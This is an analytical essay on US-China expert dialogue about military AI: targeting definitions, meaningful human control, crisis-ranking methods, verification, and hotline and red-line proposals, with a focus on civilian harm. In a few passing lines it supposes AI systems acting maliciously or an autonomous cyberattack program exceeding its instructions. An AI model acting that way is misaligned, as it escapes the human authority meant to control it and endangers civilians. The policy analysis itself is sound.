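The American team quoted a 2013 manual on joint targeting to define the steps of an attack. In "target validation", the attacker checks that a target still serves the commander's objectives, that its location is accurate, and that striking it complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force). The entry does not assign this work to a person or a program, though it was presumably written with human staff in mind.

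The Chinese team assigned much of the work of identifying and confirming targets to the AI system. The team defined "target identification" as the system working out what the target is and whether it is friend or foe. In "target confirmation", the system checks that identification and confirms that the target is a lawful object of attack under the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

This seems to conflict with the Chinese entry on human control, in which people confirm the target. The easiest way to reconcile the two is to suppose that the program gives a legal opinion and a person then makes the final decision. The human-control entry allows some reliance on the machine, since it only rules out relying on it *exclusively*. A later step, "decision confirmation", reviews the AI system's decision for legality and risk. However, the compilers describe this step as a series of "processes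 and mechanisms" and do not require a person to carry it out, so software could end up doing the review.

Even if a person makes the final decision, the order of the steps matters. Jeong and Yeo warn of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's judgment uncritically. An officer who sees a truck already labelled "lawful target" has to find a reason to disagree, probably in a hurry. The officer would be a more independent check if they judged the image before seeing the label.

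The machine's confirmation also covers only part of the legal question. It can establish that an ammunition truck is a lawful target, but the Chinese entry on target confirmation does not mention proportionality. The later legality review and the American check against the law of war could both cover proportionality, but neither team included it explicitly.

In the American entries, the truck-hunting munition finds its target after launch, so nobody can validate that particular truck in advance. Either the operator approves a class of targets in a certain area, or the munition validates the truck itself. The American team did not choose between these possibilities, although its definition of an autonomous weapon system covers both.

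### What the teams left undefined

The American glossary has no entry on distinction, proportionality or civilians, despite the 2020 principles and two rounds of additions to the glossary. The 2024 Chinese glossary mentions distinction, proportionality and precaution once, as conditions for an acceptable weapon, but does not define them. Its entry on non-lethal weapons also mentions "unnecessary collateral casualties".

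The teams defined "ammunition" and "chain of command", which are hardly AI terms, so the glossaries' focus on AI doesn't fully justify the omission. One could also argue that treaties already define these rules, but an entry on proportionality would have been especially useful because the dialogue's own texts use the word in two senses.

The nine terms added in 2025 are further removed from civilians in ordinary attacks. Judging by the American list, they deal mostly with catastrophe, escalation and the control of AI. One of them, the AI-powered military crisis, became the subject of later papers. The American team defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. It defines an existential risk by the same percentages, applied to the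 whole world. The team cites a book on American defence planning in the 1960s, when officials used similar figures to judge how much nuclear destruction would deter the Soviet Union.

Twenty percent of the population is about 68 million people in the United States and 280 million in China. A bombing campaign that killed 10,000 American civilians would reach less than one six-thousandth of the American threshold for harm to people. The proportionality rule has no minimum, so a single civilian death can make an attack unlawful if the military advantage is slight. A high threshold for "catastrophic" is fine, but neither team wrote an entry for the harm that a mistaken strike on a bus or an apartment block would cause.

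Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the Chinese entry on loss of control, came closer to the law of armed conflict. In the version Tsinghua CISS published, he borrows two legal tests for whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it helps organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions as well as funding, training or equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular acts. Li suggests applying both tests to AI systems by analogy.

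Under the overall control test, a military that built the truck-hunting munition and planned its mission would be in control if the munition hit a school bus. Under the stricter test it might not be, because nobody ordered an attack on that bus. Such tests would be a poor way to decide who is responsible, since states already answer for what their armed forces do with their weapons. Li's entry defines loss of control and does not assign blame or discuss civilians.

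### Two glossaries or one agreed text

Xiao Qian said at the webinar that a joint glossary of key nuclear terms had encouraged the teams. The five recognised nuclear powers had published it in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions. She reasoned that if five governments could reach consensus on such a sensitive subject, Chinese and American experts could attempt it too.

The precedent shows that rivals can agree on definitions, but Jeong and Yeo rightly object that the dialogue has produced no mutually agreed glossary. They are wrong, however, that the American side has no entry on meaningful human control. Both sides have one, and the entries differ, which makes a better case for the joint definition that Jeong and Yeo want.

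Separate glossaries have an advantage over a hurried compromise. If the teams had had to agree in 2024, they might have settled on a phrase such as "appropriate human control" and never discovered that one side was thinking about what the operator knows and the other about when the operator confirms. The Chinese glossary may be particularly useful to Americans. Schneider pointed out at the webinar that the United States had published policies on military AI while outsiders were still waiting for comparable Chinese documents. The glossary, written partly by scholars at a Chinese military university, fills a little of that gap, though it does not commit the Chinese military to anything.

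Forrest went much further in his opening remarks, crediting the glossary with the Biden–Xi pledge on nuclear weapons. The glossary is unlikely to have led to the pledge, because the experts had reached that position months before the glossaries appeared, and neither glossary has an entry on nuclear decisions.

The benefit Dong described, learning why the definitions differ, depends on what the teams do after comparing them. They may have discussed the differences in private, but they have published the definitions without commentary, so readers have to work out the reasons themselves.

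## The later papers on AI-caused military crises and human control

In a later exchange, participants in the dialogue criticise one another's ideas in print. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, proposes a method for deciding which dangers of military AI the two governments should address first. Colin Kahl, Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, respond, and Sisson closes the exchange with a reply. CISS posted the response by Xiao (2025) on 18 November, so the exchange dates from that month or shortly before.

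Civilians are more prominent here than in the glossaries. Sisson says she wants to make states less likely to use AI-enabled platforms in ways that harm civilians, and she is especially worried about harm to whole societies or to humanity's survival. She distinguishes governance, which makes a crisis less likely, from preparedness, which limits the damage if one happens. A rule that only a person may launch a missile would be governance, while backup generators for hospitals would be preparedness. The rest of her paper is mainly about governance.

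### How a crisis begins and grows

Sisson defines an AI-powered military crisis as an interaction between states that has four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. Suppose glare from the sea interferes with the camera on an unmanned patrol boat (initiation). The boat fires on a foreign coastguard ship (action), killing six of its crew and two people on a fishing boat nearby (effect). The other country then sinks a destroyer (response). If it uses an AI-enabled weapon, that weapon may also fail, and the crisis can escalate further.

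Three kinds of technical failure can start a crisis. The first is an error in the model that engineers can identify, such as one caused by mislabelled pictures. The second is an error they cannot identify, because the model's workings are opaque or the AI is malicious. In the third, a natural event distorts the signals a system receives, as when a solar storm corrupts satellite data.

Governments can also start a crisis through the way they use AI. Sisson lists four kinds of use, depending on whether the platform disrupts or destroys a target's function and whether the government intended this. Flooding a radar with false signals disrupts it, while a missile or a cyberattack can destroy it. She groups accidental acts with unauthorised ones, although a drone that strays off course is different from an officer who attacks against orders.

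A missile fired by mistake looks the same on radar as one fired on purpose, so the targeted country's government may retaliate for an attack that nobody ordered.

### Ranking two systems

Governments cannot address every possible crisis at once, so Sisson wants them to agree on how to rank the causes and responses. She offers three methods: multiplying the probability of a crisis by its seriousness, counting the foreseeable scenarios in which a type of system could cause one, or judging how close the technology is to military use.

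The choice can change the order. Take two invented systems, an armed patrol boat that identifies ships by itself and a program that plans and launches cyberattacks on power grids. Suppose the boat has a 10% chance each year of starting a crisis that would kill 30 civilians, and the program, once in service, would have a 1% chance each year of starting one that would kill 5,000.

| Method | Patrol boat | Cyberattack program | Higher priority |
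|---|---|---|---|
| Probability × seriousness | 3 expected deaths a year | 50 expected deaths a year | Program |
| Foreseeable scenarios | 12 | 5 | Boat |
| Maturity | In service | Five years away | Boat |

The first result depends heavily on the program's yearly chance of starting a crisis, which nobody knows. If that chance were one in 2,000 instead of one in 100, the program's expected toll would fall to 2.5 deaths and the boat would come first. Sisson acknowledges that there is no widely accepted way to estimate such probabilities. The number of scenarios depends on what analysts can foresee and how they divide up the possibilities, since mistaking a fishing boat for a warship in fog and mistaking one at night could count as one scenario or two. Maturity depends on predictions that analysts must keep updating. Sisson sees no reason to trust any of the methods more than the others.

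Sun considers maturity the most practical method but warns that a technology that seems immature may suddenly come into use. He therefore prefers a hybrid that gives priority to systems close to deployment while continuing to monitor the rest. In the example, the governments would write rules for the boat now and keep monitoring the program.

Sisson lets states rank systems by the severity of their effects on civilians, but also lets them rank by probability, number of scenarios or maturity alone. Two governments could therefore follow her method and give priority to a system that endangers two pilots over one that endangers a city.

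### Why promises about AI are hard to check

In his response to Sisson, Kahl argues that even governments that agree on priorities may struggle to find workable limits. Past attempts at arms control suggest that cooperation is especially difficult when military and civilian uses of a technology are hard to tell apart. This is a problem for AI because the same software may be used in both civilian and military networks, and an observer can seldom tell a military drone that uses AI from one that does not.

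Kahl points out that the openness needed to check compliance with an agreement can create security weaknesses and fears of espionage, which discourage governments from agreeing in the first place. Suppose two countries agree that a certain type of drone must not choose its own targets. Satellite images can show how many drones are on an airfield but not which software they run. An inspector could read the code, but might also learn from it how to fool the drone, and the owner could install different software the day after the inspector left.

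He therefore recommends "no-regrets" measures, such as sharing information, that governments could try without first solving this problem. One is to exchange principles and documented processes, but not code, for testing AI in surveillance, command and weapons systems. This could help civilians if a military whose engineers test classifiers on balanced sets of pictures learned that the other side tests them on realistic city traffic. The exchange would not reveal how often either side's weapons make mistakes.

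Kahl also proposes a pledge that a person must authorise any use of weapons when American and Chinese forces meet in peacetime, such as when a fighter intercepts another aircraft or one ship shadows another. The pledge would give some protection to nearby fishing crews and airliners. But it would not cover a war, when far more attacks would put civilians at risk. After a shooting, the other side would have to rely on the shooter's claim that a person had authorised it.

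He also proposes a standard procedure for communicating when an AI-enabled platform has unintended effects. That could help even after a mistaken strike, if it discouraged retaliation.

Kahl takes hope from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals. But those agreements dealt largely with missiles and launchers that each side could count, and Kahl himself argues that military AI is much harder to observe. The precedent is good evidence that enemies can negotiate, but weaker evidence that they can verify limits on software.

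### Human control in name only

Sun's response to Sisson focuses more on the people who operate these systems. He uses three common terms for their role. With a human "in the loop", the system needs a person's approval to act. With a human "on the loop", it acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. With a human "out of the loop", it acts without approval or supervision.

Sun would require a human in or on the loop for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations, partly to ensure compliance with international humanitarian law. He would gradually let some surveillance and logistics systems operate without a human in or on the loop, provided the systems are reliable and their actions can be traced afterwards.

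Sun's standard is looser than the one in the Chinese glossary's entry on meaningful human control. The truck-hunting munition described earlier would probably meet Sun's standard, even though nobody confirms its target before the strike.

The line between surveillance and target identification is also hard to draw. Suppose a program watches a town for a month and labels a house as a militia's meeting place. It has not fired at anyone, so Sun might let it work unsupervised. But if an officer later picks targets from the program's list, the program has already made the most important judgment about that house. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that advice from such programs can lead to misidentified targets and more collateral damage "even where a human remains formally in control".

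Sun writes that in many systems with a human supposedly in or on the loop, the person gives only formal approval or symbolic oversight and has little real opportunity to intervene. He wants militaries to be able to demonstrate that control is real, but does not propose a test. A military could insert known false targets during exercises and count how many its officers catch. This would be more informative than records of how many recommendations an officer rejected, since an officer who approves all of them may be careless or may have an excellent program.

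Sun proposes a detailed log of errors, with regular reports on cases where a system's decisions differ greatly from what people expected. One of his examples is a drone that misidentifies a target. This is the closest suggestion in the exchange to a way of measuring failures of distinction. But a log contains only the errors that someone discovers. If a drone destroys a truck and nobody finds out who was inside, the strike may be recorded as a success.

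### Mutual suspicion and red lines

Xiao agrees with Sisson that China and the United States have a special responsibility to prevent military AI from harming civilians. But she doubts that they can cooperate closely unless they escape what the political scientist John Herz in 1950 called the "security dilemma", in which a state arms itself to feel safer, its rival feels less safe and does the same, and both end up less secure. One of her examples is American controls on technology exports, which Washington defends as protecting its national security and Beijing sees as an attempt to contain China.

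She takes Sisson's remark that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a crisis as a sign of this dilemma. That seems mistaken, because the main obstacle to an estimate is a lack of data about military AI failures, which two close allies would also face.

Xiao calls rebuilding basic trust the only viable path forward. She suggests that the two governments begin with academic and technical discussions, such as one about Sisson's ranking, and cooperate first on less sensitive subjects. If they waited for trust before making any agreement, they might never start, since rivals build trust partly by keeping small agreements.

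Xiao and Sun both want "red lines" but define them differently. Sun means military uses of AI that the major powers should agree never to adopt. Xiao means sensitive areas where the two countries accept that they cannot cooperate, though she warns against continually expanding these areas. The difference matters for civilians because a weapon that chooses human targets could be forbidden under Sun's definition but left undiscussed by the governments under Xiao's. Xiao cites the nuclear pledge as proof that the two countries can still agree on matters of existential importance, which would not include a mistaken strike on a bus.

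Sisson answers all three in a closing comment. She accepts that her model leaves out technical detail and the political setting. She writes that most discussion of the risk to civilians is either too technical for decision-makers or too abstract to act on. She wanted a simple structure that people from both countries could use to prepare for a time when politics is less rigid. This is a fair answer to Sun, whose additions fit easily into her model. It answers Kahl less well, because even governments that agree on what to limit first need a way to check each other's compliance.

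### Judging a single attack

Sisson's method is useful for tracing how a malfunction could lead to war. It covers some harm that the rules on targeting do not prevent. For example, a strike on a remote radar station might hurt no civilians and comply with the rules on distinction and proportionality, yet provoke a war that kills thousands.

Sisson's model is much less useful for deciding whether an attack is lawful. Suppose one commander uses an AI-enabled missile to destroy an ammunition depot, expecting two civilian deaths, and another uses one to destroy a single truck, expecting 40. The model classifies both as intentional destruction. Only the rule on proportionality distinguishes the two attacks, and neither Sisson nor the three respondents explain how an officer or a program should apply it.

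In the model, civilian deaths can also provoke a response from the harmed country. This fits a confrontation between two powerful states. But a government fighting a militia may use AI to choose targets in its own cities, and its mistakes may kill hundreds of people without starting a confrontation with any other state. Such deaths would fall outside Sisson's definition of a crisis, although the basic rules protecting civilians apply in civil wars too.

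### The September 2026 proposals

Sisson returned to the subject of human control in *Advancing human control of military AI*, which Brookings published in September 2026, about two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. She wrote it with Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai. Both have taken part in the dialogue, according to the Reuters report *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026).

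Sisson proposed that only humans have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell whether the rival government had ordered the attack.

Jiang wanted red lines to stop AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also called for protections for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare. If these protections applied even when a person orders the attack, they would go considerably further than Sisson's rule, which would not stop a general from personally ordering a cyberattack that shuts down a city's power supply.

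Jiang also asked for a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. The separate glossary entries and the loosely worded understanding on military decisions that Bessent announced in November show that this is a real danger. But a definition may take time. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, a brief written outside the dialogue, Jiang called for more research on actual military uses to establish what such control looks like in practice.

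His remaining proposal was a military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's defensive program responded automatically to suspicious activity, the other country might mistake that response for an attack. Officials could use the hotline to explain that the action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Baptista and Chen cite a serious objection from Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University. Chinese officials refused American calls during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023, and she argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the leadership has chosen a response, which may take days.

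The proposals as reported focus on nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and communication, with much less on conventional targeting. But the week after they appeared, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, cited AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran as evidence that AI now plays a key role on the battlefield.

### The June 2026 report

CISS researchers had already considered a narrower hotline in their June report. In his chapter, *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi Haotian (2026), an associate professor at Peking University, suggests that officials use it only to establish whether an AI-related anomaly is real, faked, contained or spreading. They would leave the question of blame for later and quickly exchange a few facts: when the incident happened, which sector it affected, how confident they were about who caused it, whether anyone might have faked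 the signals, and what they had done to contain it.

A short form partly meets Freeman's objection, because a duty officer can fill one in more easily than negotiate. It would still work only if China's leaders had authorised the officer in advance to send it. To help protect civilians, the form should also include how many people are in danger and where. If a drone disables a ferry, rescuers need the ferry's position more urgently than either government needs to know who was responsible.

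Qi also sees room, perhaps in the future, for limited sharing of testing practices and safety information about algorithms. He proposes that the two governments support at least a minimal principle at the United Nations that militaries should use AI-enabled weapons only under certain conditions and in certain ways, even without full standards for applying it. This principle is vaguer than the dialogue's own 2020 principles, but it would have the advantage of government endorsement.

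Qi warns that opaque algorithms and unreliable data can mislead people and cause a "humanitarian tragedy". But he considers AI's effects relatively limited at the tactical level, where it helps individual units find and strike targets, and more dangerous when they extend to whole theatres of war or nuclear deterrence. This ranking is reasonable if the main fear is war between China and the United States. At the tactical level, however, a mistaken label can kill people living near a target, and many small mistakes can add up to a large number of deaths.

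His chapter also explains why control over the final decision may not be enough. AI is spreading through the systems that inform commanders, so a person can keep sole authority to fire while depending on software for almost everything they know about the target.

In another chapter of the report by Xiao and colleagues, Sun advises the two countries to deepen the principles they already share before starting substantive military talks or technical cooperation. He thinks nuclear forces are too sensitive for much openness and that the countries lack verification and trust. He is more cautious here than in his response to Sisson, where he suggested advance notice of deployments and joint crisis simulations.

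Sun would start with the pledge on nuclear weapons. He would encourage other nuclear powers to adopt it and perhaps extend it to other strategic weapons. He would then break down nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into individual steps to find where AI creates risks. His caution may keep the talks going, but it would delay discussion of error rates and of how long an officer needs to check a target.

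The two teams could apply the same step-by-step method to the 2020 principles without discussing any real weapon. They could trace an imaginary strike on a truck from the first sensor image to the explosion and mark each point where someone could still discover that the truck was carrying families.
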